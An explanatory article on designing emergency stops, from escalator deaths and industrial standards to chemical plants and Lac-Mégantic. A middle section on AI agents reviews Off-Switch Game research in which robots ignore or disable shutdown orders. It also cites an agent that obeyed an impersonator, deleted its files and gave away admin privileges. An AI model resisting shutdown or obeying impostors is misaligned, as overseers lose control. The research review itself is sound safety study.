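# Designing emergency overrides for AI that resist misuse and still work in a crisis

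## What an emergency override is and the two ways it fails

An override is any control that lets a person halt an automated system or take over from it. A pilot uses one to disconnect an autopilot. The red button at the foot of an escalator is a narrower kind of override called an emergency stop, whose only purpose is to halt a system quickly to prevent or limit harm. In practice, the two differ mostly in the skill they require, because the pilot has to fly the aircraft afterwards, while the person who stops the escalator has nothing more to do.

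Escalator stop buttons are about as simple as emergency stops get, but they still fail in two opposite ways. A missed stop is a real emergency in which nobody uses the stop, somebody uses it too late, or it does not work. A needless stop is one that happens when there is no emergency. Transit authorities in Boston and Washington have experienced, or at least feared, both problems.

### The Davis station escalator

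Shortly before 5 a.m. on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey, a 40-year-old carpenter, fell near the bottom of a down escalator at Davis station in Somerville, near Boston. The steps caught his clothing and pulled it tight around his throat. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) reports that riders went by for more than twenty minutes and nobody pressed the marked stop button beside them. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21. McCluskey died ten days later.

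Accounts differ on what the riders did. Kimberley Braddish, in the news report *Escalator accident*, wrote that more than a dozen commuters walked past without stopping to help. Perez, drawing on the Boston Globe, reports that two of them briefly pulled at McCluskey before moving on, and the trade magazine Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026) reports that a passer-by called 911 after roughly 18 minutes. The discrepancy matters to a designer because someone who tugs at a trapped man has noticed the emergency and is willing to act, and a better sign might have led them to press the button. A sign would probably do much less for someone who had already decided to walk on.

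On 31 July 2026 the same escalator caught a woman's clothing. By then the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA), which runs the station, had launched a campaign reminding riders that they could press the emergency stop buttons. This time, according to Perez, somebody pressed one within about two minutes. *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026), from the Boston television station WHDH, reported that the person just ahead of the woman pressed it. She went to hospital with a hand injury.

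The two incidents show that riders can leave a working, marked and unguarded button alone while a man strangles beside it, and that riders can also use that button promptly. They are weak evidence that the campaign worked, and a weak basis for policy. Suppose the campaign changed nothing, and riders press the button promptly in a fixed share *p* of entrapments. The chance of a miss followed by a prompt use is then (1 − *p*) × *p*, which is 25% if *p* is 50%. If the campaign instead doubled the share from 40% to 80%, the chance of the same sequence is 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%. The sequence is therefore only about twice as likely with a very successful campaign as with a useless one.

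Even that assumes the two incidents were otherwise alike, and they were not. The riders who passed McCluskey were on a parallel staircase before dawn, while the woman's helper was on the escalator with her. News of the first death had presumably taught many Boston riders about the button, regardless of the posters. Riders had also used such buttons before the campaign. In 2021, an ascending escalator at Boston's Back Bay station suddenly ran backwards, injuring nine people, and CBS News reported that a passenger found the emergency stop and hit it. In NECN's *MBTA investigates Back Bay escalator malfunction that injured 9*, she said she already knew there was a stop button and went looking for it. Her account makes it plausible that advance knowledge helps, as a campaign assumes, but it is one person's account.

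More cases from the same network would help, but they are infrequent. Jamaica Plain News (2015) counted at least two people strangled on MBTA escalators in the preceding decade, one in 2005 and one in 2009. Entrapments that end well get less coverage. City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026), a short notice from the fire service, describes one from June 2026, when passers-by pressed the stop for a person whose loose clothing had caught in the steps, and firefighters freed the person unhurt. Reports like these can't be used to calculate a rate of missed stops, because the misses that kill are the most likely to reach the newspapers. In film of public conflicts, at least one bystander usually steps in, which suggests that Davis was unusual, but people may respond differently to an escalator accident than to a fight.

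### When a stop counts as missed

A death does not prove that someone failed to press the emergency stop in time. In 2018, a man in a powered wheelchair drove onto an ascending escalator at Washington's Columbia Heights Metro station and fell backwards from near the top. The steps then dragged him a short way up from the bottom until another customer pressed the emergency stop. He died, according to the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Adoption of WMATA Final Report E18438* (2019). The button could stop the dragging but could not prevent the fall, which was over before anyone had a reason to press it.

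"Too late" also needs a time limit. WMSC's *2026.06.05 Rhode Island Ave B04 Escalator Inspection* (2026) describes an incident at Rhode Island Avenue, another Washington station, in which a person with a pushcart lost balance on an escalator in 2026 and fell backwards down it. The station manager shut the escalators down about 57 seconds later. Whether 57 seconds is late depends on what the machine is doing to the person. The delay may make no difference to someone lying clear of the steps, but it could use up most of the time available to save someone with cloth tightening around the neck. A designer who wants to count missed stops has to set the time limit from the speed of the harm before looking at the records.

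### Needless stops and barriers

Washington's transit authority once worried more about the opposite failure, misuse. It did not publicise its escalators' emergency stop buttons because it feared that "pranksters will trigger them" and riders would fall, according to a March 1989 Washington Post report quoted by Perez. The authority ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. The fear had some basis, since an emergency stop takes effect at once and can throw people off their feet. The episode shows that hiding a button can contribute to a death, but without a count of prank stops before and after the signs went up, it is unclear how much misuse hiding the buttons prevented.

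Needless stops can come from accidents, honest mistakes or misuse. An accident happens when a suitcase knocks the button or a toddler leans on it. In an honest mistake, a person means to use the control but is wrong about the situation or about what the control does. Misuse is the deliberate use of an override without good reason, and it ranges from pranks to sabotage.

Honest mistakes are the easiest of these to overlook. A letter to the Washington Post, in a column reposted as TransportGooru's *WashPost's Dr. Gridlock*, describes a fight on a Washington train. Passengers in the middle of the carriage opened a red emergency box to get the operator's attention. They found a brake lever but no call button, so they pulled the lever. The train stopped, and two police officers boarded about five minutes later. This is one rider's recollection, and the case is borderline because the fight was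 real. Still, the passengers needed to talk to the operator and ended up stopping the train instead.

The three kinds should be kept apart because they call for different remedies. A raised rim around a button prevents accidental knocks but won't stop a prankster. A clearer label, or a separate call button, would have helped the passengers on the train. A fine may deter pranks, but if it also falls on people who were wrong in good faith, everyone else will learn to hesitate. London's railway byelaws therefore forbid setting off an emergency system only when the person acts "without reasonable cause". It can be hard to tell the kinds apart afterwards. As Perez points out, a button open to everyone leaves no trace of who pressed it, and in *Holzhauer v. Saks & Co.* (1997) a Maryland court would not presume that the escalator's operator was to blame either.

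A barrier is anything that makes an override harder to trigger. The usual barriers are covers, delays, codes and second approvals, but Washington's silence about its buttons was also one, since people seldom press a button they do not know about. A barrier slows both pranksters and rescuers, and a designer can at best hope that it slows pranksters more. ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machinery, leaves little room for heavier barriers. It describes the function as "initiated by a single human action", which a second person's approval would contradict. Removing barriers is not always enough either, since riders at Davis missed the emergency stop even though it had none.

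### Perez's four questions

Perez argues that the phrase "kill switch" misleads people into treating a stop as hardware, when whether a stop works depends mostly on rules and institutions. He breaks the design of any stop into four questions. Technical affordances concern what can be stopped, at what point, how quickly and with what side effects. Interruption authority concerns who may stop it, under what conditions and over whose objection. Epistemic triggers concern what evidence justifies a stop. Epistemic standing concerns whose knowledge counts in starting, confirming or contesting a stop.

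The last two can look like one question asked twice, and for an escalator they nearly are, because the evidence is a person caught in the steps and anybody can see it. They separate in a chemical plant. There the evidence may be a pressure reading that has crossed a limit fixed in advance, and a visitor who walks past the gauge learns nothing from it. Perez's answers for four kinds of system, in condensed form, are these:

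| | Escalator | Chemical plant | Railway | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What can be stopped | The whole machine, at once and usually safely | The process, in a set order; an abrupt halt is itself dangerous | A train, with effects on the rest of the network | Parts of the system; the others may run on |
| Who may stop it | Anyone present | Qualified operators, regulators, courts | Passengers raise the alarm; drivers and controllers check it and can act themselves | Developer, deployer and infrastructure operator, each for its own part |
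| What evidence justifies it | A hazard in plain sight | Limits set beforehand in standards and licences | Triggers in the rule book for each role | Mostly the firm's own judgement, on evidence the system can corrupt |
| Whose knowledge counts | Anybody's | Certified experts and officials | Passengers' and professionals' | Split among developer, deployer and user |

The framework is useful as a checklist because proposals for an AI "off switch" often answer the first question in detail and pass over the rest. Davis is an awkward case for it, because all four questions had good answers there: the escalator could stop, anyone was allowed to stop it, the evidence was in plain sight, and understanding it took no expertise. Still, nobody stopped it for more than twenty minutes. Perez recognizes this gap and gives an example from aviation, where rules require pilots to abandon an unstable landing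 approach and go around, but pilots do so in only about 3% of such approaches. A designer therefore also has to ask whether the people who are able and allowed to stop the system will actually do it.

### AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks in many steps, with little human supervision. A chatbot can describe how to delete a file, but an agent with access to the file system can delete it. The language model inside the agent only produces text, which can include requests such as sending an email. An ordinary program carries out those requests using credentials, which are the passwords and digital keys that let a person or program use an account or service. Several parties might need to stop such a system. A user may see it selling shares they meant to keep. The firm that deploys it may find it giving away customers' data, and the developer of the underlying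 model may discover a fault that affects every deployment. A government may want to step in on behalf of other people, as the United States did in June 2026, when it ordered the AI company Anthropic, on national-security grounds, to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. These parties can halt an agent at different places, from the user's own account to the computers the model runs on, but Perez judges that none of them can stop all of it.

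Both failures carry over to AI agents. Perez imagines an agent that controls a connected oven and lets it overheat while the only person at home is a child with no account. The child is best placed to act but has no permissions, and there is no red button on the wall. Perez also had two language models classify some 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm. Roughly 80% of the 1,213 he kept for analysis involved no stop. This figure doesn't measure how often people missed a chance to stop a system, because some of those incidents may have involved nothing anyone could have stopped, and a system that somebody halts before it does damage is unlikely to enter a database of harms.

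Agents have also shut down needlessly. In one case that Perez cites, a stranger changed his display name to that of an agent's owner and told the agent to shut down. The agent complied, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges, because it identified its owner mainly by the name and the tone of the conversation.

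## Weighing missed stops against needless ones

Missed and needless stops rarely do equal harm. On an escalator, a needless stop usually causes a few minutes' delay and sometimes a fall, while a missed one can kill someone. That difference should decide how sure a person needs to be before pressing the stop button, and it also affects how heavily a designer should guard it.

### How sure a person needs to be

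Let *p* be the probability that the emergency is real, *L* the loss from a missed stop and *S* the cost of a needless one. Leaving the machine running costs *p* × *L* on average, and stopping it costs (1 − *p*) × *S*. Stopping is the cheaper choice when *p* × *L* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *S*, which rearranges to

*p* > *S* / (*S* + *L*)

If a missed stop costs 10 million dollars and a needless one 50,000, a person should press once the chance that a stop is needed reaches 50,000 / 10,050,000, or about 0.5% (one in 200). If everybody pressed exactly at that threshold, about 199 of every 200 stops would be needless, and pressing would still cost no more on average than holding back. A log full of needless stops therefore isn't enough for a reviewer to conclude that staff are too quick to press.

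Doctors use the same rule when they must decide whether to treat a patient without a firm diagnosis. *The threshold model revisited* credits it to Pauker and Kassirer, who looked for the probability of disease at which treating and not treating have equal expected value. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* writes this threshold as 1 / (1 + benefit/harm). This equals *S* / (*S* + *L*), with the harm of treating a healthy patient in place of *S* and the benefit of treating a sick one in place of *L*. In two examples from *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, a doctor may treat for malaria when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but will want near certainty before starting chemotherapy.

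Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, applies the idea to the body's defences. Pain, vomiting and anxiety often occur when there is no danger, because a false alarm does little harm and a missed danger can be fatal. Nesse adds that better information reduces false alarms without reducing safety. For an emergency stop, that could mean a camera or window that lets the person at the button see whether the machine has caught anyone.

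*L* should include only the harm that a stop can still prevent, so at Columbia Heights it excluded the fall. If a stop would prevent only half of a 10-million-dollar loss, *L* is 5 million and the threshold roughly doubles, to 1%. The formula also leaves out the option of waiting. If the harm is slow enough, a person can often take two seconds to look before deciding.

### Comparing designs over a year

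The threshold is advice for a person acting in good faith. It does nothing about a prankster, who knows there is no emergency and presses anyway. A designer choosing a barrier has to count both the emergencies that the barrier causes people to miss and the misuse that it prevents:

yearly cost = emergencies × share missed × *L* + misuse attempts × share that succeed × *S*

The numbers below are invented to illustrate the calculation. The site has one emergency a decade (0.1 a year) and 20 misuse attempts a year, and *L* is 10 million dollars throughout.

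| Design | Emergencies missed | Misuse that succeeds | Yearly cost if *S* = 50,000 | Yearly cost if *S* = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open button | 10% | 100% | 1,100,000 | 140,000 |
| Covered button | 15% | 20% | 350,000 | 158,000 |
| Two-person approval | 50% | 1% | 510,000 | 500,400 |

With needless stops at 50,000 dollars each, pranks account for a million of the open button's 1.1 million. The cover removes most of that and adds only 50,000 in missed emergencies. Two-person approval nearly abolishes misuse, but half a million a year in missed emergencies is too much to pay for it. (The 50% is as invented as the rest; how often several approvers fail to agree in time is a calculation of its own.)

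If a needless stop costs only 2,000 dollars, perhaps because the machine comes to rest gently and restarts in a minute, the open button becomes the cheapest design. Adding a cover then slightly raises the total cost. Reducing the cost of a needless stop saves 960,000 dollars a year compared with the original open button, while covering that button saves 750,000.

A gentler stop can have its own drawbacks. Washington's escalators had a "glide stop" for ordinary halts, which according to Perez brought the steps to rest within 60 inches. Using it in emergencies would spare riders a jolt, but it could also drag trapped clothing another metre and a half. The invented numbers leave considerable room for this drawback, since the open button with the gentler stop would have to miss 31% of emergencies before it did as much harm overall as the covered button with the harsher one. Sabotage is a harder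 problem because a saboteur can choose the moment when a halt does the most damage, so the relevant value of *S* is the worst case rather than the average.

The sum also leaves out accidental presses and honest mistakes. A designer can add a term for accidents, since a cover blocks many of them too. Honest mistakes need more care, because a good-faith press above the threshold was worth making even if it proves needless.

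### Which inputs change the ranking

For a fixed set of designs, the choice depends only on the ratio of emergencies × *L* to misuse attempts × *S*. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) make the same point about software that sorts cases into two classes. The frequencies and costs of the two errors can all change without changing the problem, as long as this ratio stays the same. In the first example, both products come to a million dollars a year, so the ratio is 1. The cover is best between about 0.54 and 16, two-person approval is best below that range, and the open button is best above it. Cutting *S* to 2,000 raised the ratio to 25.

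The next table shows how much each input must change, with the others held at their starting values, before the covered button no longer ranks first.

| Input | Value used | Two-person approval wins if it is | Open button wins if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies a year | 0.1 | below 0.054 | above 1.6 |
| Loss from a missed stop | 10 million | below 5.4 million | above 160 million |
| Misuse attempts a year | 20 | above 37 | below 1.25 |
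| Cost of a needless stop | 50,000 | above 92,000 | below 3,125 |

A twofold error is enough to change the choice to two-person approval, and that is a small error for rare disasters. Suppose a site has recorded one emergency in ten years. The 95% confidence interval for the yearly rate runs from about 0.0025 to 0.56, a range of more than 200-fold. Two-person approval is better at the low end of that range, but the cover is better at the high end. Ten years of records are therefore not enough to choose between them, and few machines stay unchanged for much longer than that.

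The share of emergencies missed is even harder to estimate. To distinguish a miss rate of 10% from one of 15% by the usual statistical standards (80% power at the 5% level), an investigator would need to observe about 700 real emergencies with each design. At one emergency a decade, that is 7,000 years of operation per design, so the data would have to come from thousands of sites or from drills. Whether the difference matters depends on *S*. At 50,000 dollars, the covered button remains the best choice until it misses 31% of emergencies, so a rough estimate is enough. At 2,000 dollars, the open button is the only close alternative, and the covered button is better only if it misses no more than about 13%. Nobody is likely to know the miss rate that precisely.

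The inputs on the misuse side are easier to estimate because a needless stop leaves a halted machine and usually a record, though measured rates differ widely between systems. *S* is the only one of the four inputs in the table that a designer can both measure and change, which is a good reason to work on reducing the losses from stopping before working on the guard.

### The Off-Switch Game

Unlike an escalator, an AI system that pursues a goal might interfere with its own stop button, because it usually can't reach the goal once somebody has switched it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when such a system would do better by leaving the switch alone. The answer depends on the same two errors, a needless stop that prevents a useful action and a missed stop that allows a harmful one.

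The game has one robot, one human and one possible action for the robot. The action is worth *U* to the human, and *U* may be negative. The human knows *U* but cannot state it explicitly, and the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first. It can act at once, bypassing the off switch, for a payoff of *U*. It can switch itself off, for a payoff of zero. Or it can propose the action and wait, and the human then either allows it (payoff *U*) or switches the robot off (payoff zero). The robot's sole aim is to maximize the human's payoff, so both players have the same goal.

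*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. Rob, an AI assistant, can book an expensive hotel for Alice or ask her first. As far as Rob knows, the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average. If she refuses, the payoff is zero. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average, which is better than 10 because Alice refuses exactly the bookings that would have hurt her.

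Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, deferring to a rational human is never worse than the robot's other choices, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The gain is the expected benefit from the good cases (here 0.6 × 30 = 18) or the expected harm from the bad ones (0.4 × 20 = 8), whichever is smaller. It shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If Rob puts the booking's value between −10 and 90, asking is worth 40.5 and booking outright is worth 40, so the gain is only half a point.

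Asking gains the confident Rob only half a point, which a low rate of human error can cancel. Suppose Alice is equally likely to answer wrongly whatever she really prefers. Neth calculates that if her error rate exceeds about 1.2%, the confident Rob does better by booking without asking. The same arithmetic gives a limit of about 31% for the less confident Rob, whose range is −40 to 60.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, show that five numbers settle the robot's choice for any pattern of belief and error. They are the chance that the action is good, its average benefit if good, its average harm if bad, and the chance that the human judges correctly in each case. Deferring beats acting at once when

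chance of a bad action × chance the human stops it × average harm

is larger than

chance of a good action × chance the human stops it × average benefit

This is nearly the same as the designer's yearly sum, comparing the harm that stops prevent with the value that needless stops destroy.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more specific model of error, in which people mostly go wrong when little is at stake. A parameter *β* sets how error-prone the person is. At zero the person is perfectly rational, and at very large values they press the off switch at random. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) derives the exact condition for deferring when the robot's belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. The robot defers if the size of *μ* is at most *σ*² / (2*β*). With a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 10, it defers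 as long as *β* is at most 5. A person with a *β* of 5 wrongly stops an action worth 5 about 27% of the time. With the same mean and a standard deviation of 5, the limit on *β* falls to 1.25, so the robot defers only if the person makes that mistake at most about 2% of the time.

This model of error probably overestimates how well people act in emergencies. It implies that people make the fewest mistakes when the stakes are highest, but at Davis, riders didn't press the button even though a man's life was at stake.

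Deferring is not always desirable either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor, so putting an off switch within the child's reach would be irresponsible. In their simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves, however, that a robot with no uncertainty will disable its switch when the human is imperfectly rational.

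### Where the result breaks down

Most later work on the game relaxes one of its assumptions and finds that the robot can easily stop deferring to the human. The most serious objection concerns faults in the robot itself, since those are what an emergency stop is for. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives the robot a 10% chance of a sign error in its reward function, so that it counts a large loss to the human as a large gain. Independently, there is a 50% chance that the human's preferences make the robot's favoured action a disaster, with a loss of 50 points. Both happen 5% of the time, and the robot then ignores an order to shut down, because it can't learn about the faulty line of code from the order. Averaged over all games, these cases lose 2.5 points, more than the 2 points that the game can yield at best.

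Carey then hard-codes the robot to obey the shutdown order. The human can now secure 0.9 on average by giving up the riskier action and shutting the robot down if it misbehaves. This protection depends on one small module that engineers can check, rather than on all of the robot's beliefs being right. It fails if the robot can avoid situations where the button works.

Neth also argues that once people can send misleading signals, whether the robot defers depends on its starting beliefs about human preferences. Getting those beliefs right is presumably just as hard as writing down the preferences correctly, and the game was attractive because it seemed to spare designers that task.

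A sound robot working with a rational human may also act without asking when it knows something the human doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that has a piece of code for deleting files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. Old code on the new system fails harmlessly (a payoff of −1), while new code on the old system crashes the computer (−5). Code that matches earns 3 on version 1.0 and 5 on version 2.0. If the assistant always asks, the pair can expect a payoff of at most 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, they can expect 1.75. Telling the human more does not reliably help, since in some versions of the game the assistant defers less to a better-informed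 human.

Asking also has drawbacks, and most assistants do more than one task. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, consider a game of 100 rounds with one action worth −1 and another worth 1. If the robot proposes the bad action and the human orders it to shut down, the robot does better by staying on, because it has 99 rounds left to find the good action. Giving the human a third answer, "wait", fixes this. The human can then reject a proposal without ending the game, so a shutdown order means that nothing else is worth trying. Freedman and Gleave also observe that their disobedient robots typically pause or seek more information and seldom carry out the action the human has just refused. That failure is much milder than the one in Carey's example, though this depends on the robot's model of the human being roughly right. Agrawal and colleagues show that the guarantee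 also weakens with several machines, because machines that each defer when alone may not defer as a group unless the effect of their acting together is the sum of their separate effects.

All these results concern machines that maximise expected value. Neth accepts that assumption for the sake of argument but notes that nothing in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to it. The game is therefore a poor predictor of what a particular AI agent will do, and is more useful as a warning against letting the machine decide whether a stop is worth obeying.

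Some researchers take that decision away from the machine by ranking obedience above everything else. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that an ordinary numerical scale can't express the rule that a machine must never disobey a shutdown order, because the penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward for the task. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, builds a machine whose objectives are strictly ranked, with deference to the human above the task, and proves that it defers in a single round of the game even when human and machine have different information. (A "corrigible" machine lets people correct it or switch it off.) Such a machine gives no weight to the harm a needless stop could do. It would obey the toddler, or a stranger impersonating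 its owner, so preventing misuse depends entirely on the barriers around the control and the rules about who may use it.

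## Choosing what the stop does and the state it leaves

A machine that stops on every command can still do harm if halting it is dangerous, or if it becomes dangerous after people leave. A safe state is a condition in which people can leave a halted system without it causing further harm. An escalator is usually in a safe state once it stops moving. A chemical reactor or a train on a slope may not be, so the designer has to decide what the stop switches off and what it leaves running.

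### What ISO 13850 requires

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), usually called ISO 13850, sets the basic rules for emergency stops on machinery. It covers all machines except hand-held or hand-operated ones and those where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. A single human action must trigger the stop, which must work at all times and override every other function in every operating mode. But the stop must not interfere with other protection, such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people.

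An emergency stop must always be available, which rules out some designs. The European Commission's *Emergency Stop Devices (MD Annex I 1.2.4.3)* (2015) gives the example of the "flap stop" on some small drilling machines, a hinged yellow flap with a red button on it. Hitting the red button pushes the flap against an ordinary stop button underneath. If somebody leaves the flap open, the red button can't press the stop button, so the Commission's working group does not accept the device as an emergency stop.

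The button must be red, and any background behind it must be yellow. This wording comes from the 2006 edition of ISO's *Safety of machinery*, which was replaced in 2015, but the safety consultants Bumpus and O'Donovan describe the same colours in their summary of the newer edition. The button may have a shroud to protect it from accidental knocks.

The button latches when pressed, and the stop stays in force until a person deliberately resets it, often by twisting the button. Until then, start commands have no effect on the stopped parts. The reset must not restart the machine, which needs a separate start command. This matters on a long production line, where the person twisting the button may not see a colleague whose sleeve has caught at the other end. For pull cords that run along a machine, the 2006 edition also required the user instructions to include inspecting the whole length before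 resetting.

Another clause requires a design that lets people decide to press without first thinking through the effects of a stop. This is compatible with the threshold *S* / (*S* + *L*), which depends on those effects, if the designer considers them in advance and ensures that a needless stop does so little harm that a person who merely suspects danger is right to press. ISO accordingly requires the stop to halt dangerous movement without creating new hazards or requiring further action from anyone.

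ISO treats the emergency stop as an addition to guards and other safeguards, not a replacement for them. A guard keeps a hand out of the rollers even when nobody is paying attention, but a stop button works only after someone notices the danger and presses it. Suppose rollers pull in material at one metre a second, a bystander takes one second to press the button, and the rollers then slow steadily to a stop over half a second. In that time they draw in 1.25 metres, which is longer than an arm.

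The stop can also break. Bumpus and O'Donovan give the minimum reliability as "performance level c" or a comparable grade in another standard. Level c allows up to three dangerous failures per million hours, so on a machine that runs all year, an untested stop could have up to a 2.6% chance of failing within the year. Pressing the stop also doesn't make it safe to climb inside the machine, because ISO does not count the emergency stop as protection against an unexpected start. A maintenance worker has to disconnect the power supply and lock it off first.

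The 2015 edition is still current, but it may not be for long. Its periodic review began in October 2025. In mid-2026 ISO's catalogue listed the standard as published and at stage 90.60, meaning ISO had circulated the review's results but had not yet recorded a decision to confirm, revise or withdraw it. A designer should check the catalogue before relying on a clause. According to ABB, a maker of industrial equipment, the EU's new Machinery Regulation replaces the older directive on 20 January 2027. The EU's text on emergency stops closely matches ISO's, including the rule that they are a backup to other safeguards.

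### Three ways to bring a machine to rest

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories according to what happens to the power.

| Category | Power to the motors | Example | Suitable for an emergency stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off at once | A small bench drill whose light spindle soon stops turning | Yes |
| 1 | On until the machine has stopped, then off | A conveyor whose motor brakes the belt | Yes |
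| 2 | Stays on | A robot arm that holds its position while a worker changes a part | No |

A single machine may use all three stop categories. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, from the manual for a robot arm, describes a category 0 stop as an immediate power cut and a category 1 stop as an orderly halt followed by a power cut. In a category 2 stop, the arm slows to a halt along its planned path and its motors stay powered.

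Cutting the power at once removes the motor's ability to brake, which can make a machine take longer to stop. If friction alone slows a conveyor belt moving at 2 metres a second by 0.5 metres a second every second, the belt coasts for 4 seconds and travels another 4 metres. If the power stays on so that the motor can slow it by 4 metres a second every second, it stops in half a second and half a metre. Where a machine does have to coast, Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, part of an equipment manual, warns users to keep everyone out of the area until the machine has stopped.

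A category 1 stop relies on the motor and its controls, which may be the parts that have failed. A timer should therefore cut the power after a fixed delay, so that if the braking fails, the machine at worst coasts to a halt slightly later than it would have in a category 0 stop.

Category 2 is meant for pauses in normal work. *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the sensor manufacturer wenglor, rules it out as a response to danger, and the 2006 edition of ISO 13850 allowed only categories 0 and 1 for emergency stops. Because category 2 leaves the motors powered, a control fault could restart the machine while somebody is reaching into it. For the same reason, the EU regulation requires a machine stopped this way to monitor and maintain the stop.

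### Shutting down a chemical plant in order

An abrupt halt is dangerous in a chemical plant because a reactor can go on producing heat after every motor has stopped.

In an invented example, a reactor holds 5,000 kg of liquid at 80 °C, and a pump slowly feeds in an ingredient that gives off heat as it reacts. A stirrer mixes the liquid, and a second pump circulates cooling water. Warming the contents by one degree takes 10,000 kilojoules. When the stop happens, 200 kg of the ingredient has not yet reacted, and it will release 2,000 kilojoules per kilogram, or 400,000 in total. Without cooling, that would heat the contents by 40 degrees, to 120 °C. If the liquid starts to decompose at 110 °C and gives off gas, the vessel may burst.

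A button that cut all the power would stop the feed, but also the cooling and stirring. A better sequence closes the feed first and keeps the cooling and stirring on until the remaining ingredient has reacted. The designer can also make a total power cut survivable by feeding the ingredient more slowly. With only 100 kg unreacted at any time, the temperature would peak at 100 °C even if everything lost power.

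Plants usually place several layers of protection between a small deviation and a burst vessel. In this reactor, an alarm might sound at 85 °C. The operator then checks the reading against a second thermometer, reduces the feed and turns up the cooling. This layer helps only if the operator has time to act. If the temperature can reach the next limit in two minutes and an operator needs ten to work out what is wrong, the designer should not count the alarm as protection.

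At 95 °C an automatic shutdown takes over without any action by the operator. Its own sensors and controller close the feed valve, open the cooling fully and, if the temperature keeps rising, inject a chemical that halts the reaction. If that fails too, the rising pressure opens a relief valve or bursts a thin metal disc, and the contents escape through a pipe, ideally into a catch tank. Relief works without electricity or a decision, but it comes last because it ruins the batch and, without a catch tank, releases the chemicals the other layers were meant to contain.

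Suppose the alarm and operator fail one time in 10, the automatic shutdown one time in 100 and the relief one time in 100. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in 100,000 upsets. Suppose also that a faulty temperature sensor causes all of the shutdown's failures, and that the plant saves money by running the alarm from the same sensor. The fault then disables both layers, and the combined failure rate rises tenfold, to one in 10,000. A reviewer should therefore check what the layers share before counting them as separate protections.

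The US process-safety rule that Perez cites also requires written procedures for emergency shutdown. These must specify the conditions that require a shutdown and assign the job to qualified operators. The rule requires separate procedures for restarting afterwards.

### When loss of power leads to the safe state

An emergency may cut off the electricity or compressed air that a shutdown depends on. The EU regulation requires that neither a power failure nor the return of power create a hazard. For instance, loads must not fall, and a machine that has already received a stop command must still be able to stop.

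Designers often meet this requirement by using power to maintain the dangerous state. In the reactor, compressed air holds the feed valve open against a spring. If the air or the control signal fails, the spring closes the valve. The cooling valve works the other way round, with a spring that opens it. A spring can't keep a stirrer turning for an hour, so the stirrer needs a backup supply or a substitute, such as a pressurised cylinder of the chemical that stops the reaction.

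The drawback is that every brief power cut causes a needless stop. This is worth accepting when stopping causes little disruption, but not when each restart is risky. Designers can apply the same idea to communications, so that a lost radio link also halts the machine. The EU regulation requires this of remote-controlled mobile machines, which must stop automatically if a confirming signal does not arrive within a set time.

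Train brakes are an old example of the same approach. A pipe full of compressed air runs the length of the train, and a drop in its pressure makes each car apply its brakes from its own air tank. If the train breaks in two, the pipe opens and both halves brake. The design handles a sudden loss of air well, but it can fail when the air leaks out slowly, as happened on a train in Quebec in 2013.

### Lac-Mégantic

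Late on 5 July 2013, an engineer working alone parked a freight train at Nantes, on a slope about seven miles uphill from the town of Lac-Mégantic. It carried 7.7 million litres of crude oil in 72 tank cars. He set the hand brakes on seven vehicles and left the lead locomotive running, which supplied air to the locomotives' own brakes. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary*, the rules required the hand brakes alone to hold the train. He tested them with the locomotives' air brakes still on, so the test could not show that the hand brakes were too weak.

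The lead locomotive caught fire soon after he had left for his hotel. Firefighters pressed its emergency fuel cut-off, which put out the fire, and switched off the electrical breakers, as the railway's instructions required. The cut-off also stopped the compressor, and the air in the brakes began to leak away.

The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054* gives the braking forces, calculated from later tests. Holding the train on the slope took about 146,700 pounds of force. The hand brakes supplied 48,600 pounds, a third of that, and the locomotives' air brakes supplied 215,500 at full pressure. An hour after the shutdown, falling pressure had cut the air brakes' force to 97,400 pounds. The total was then 146,000 pounds, just short of what was needed, and the train began to roll. It reached 65 miles an hour before it derailed in the centre of town at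 about 1:15 a.m. The fire and explosions killed 47 people.

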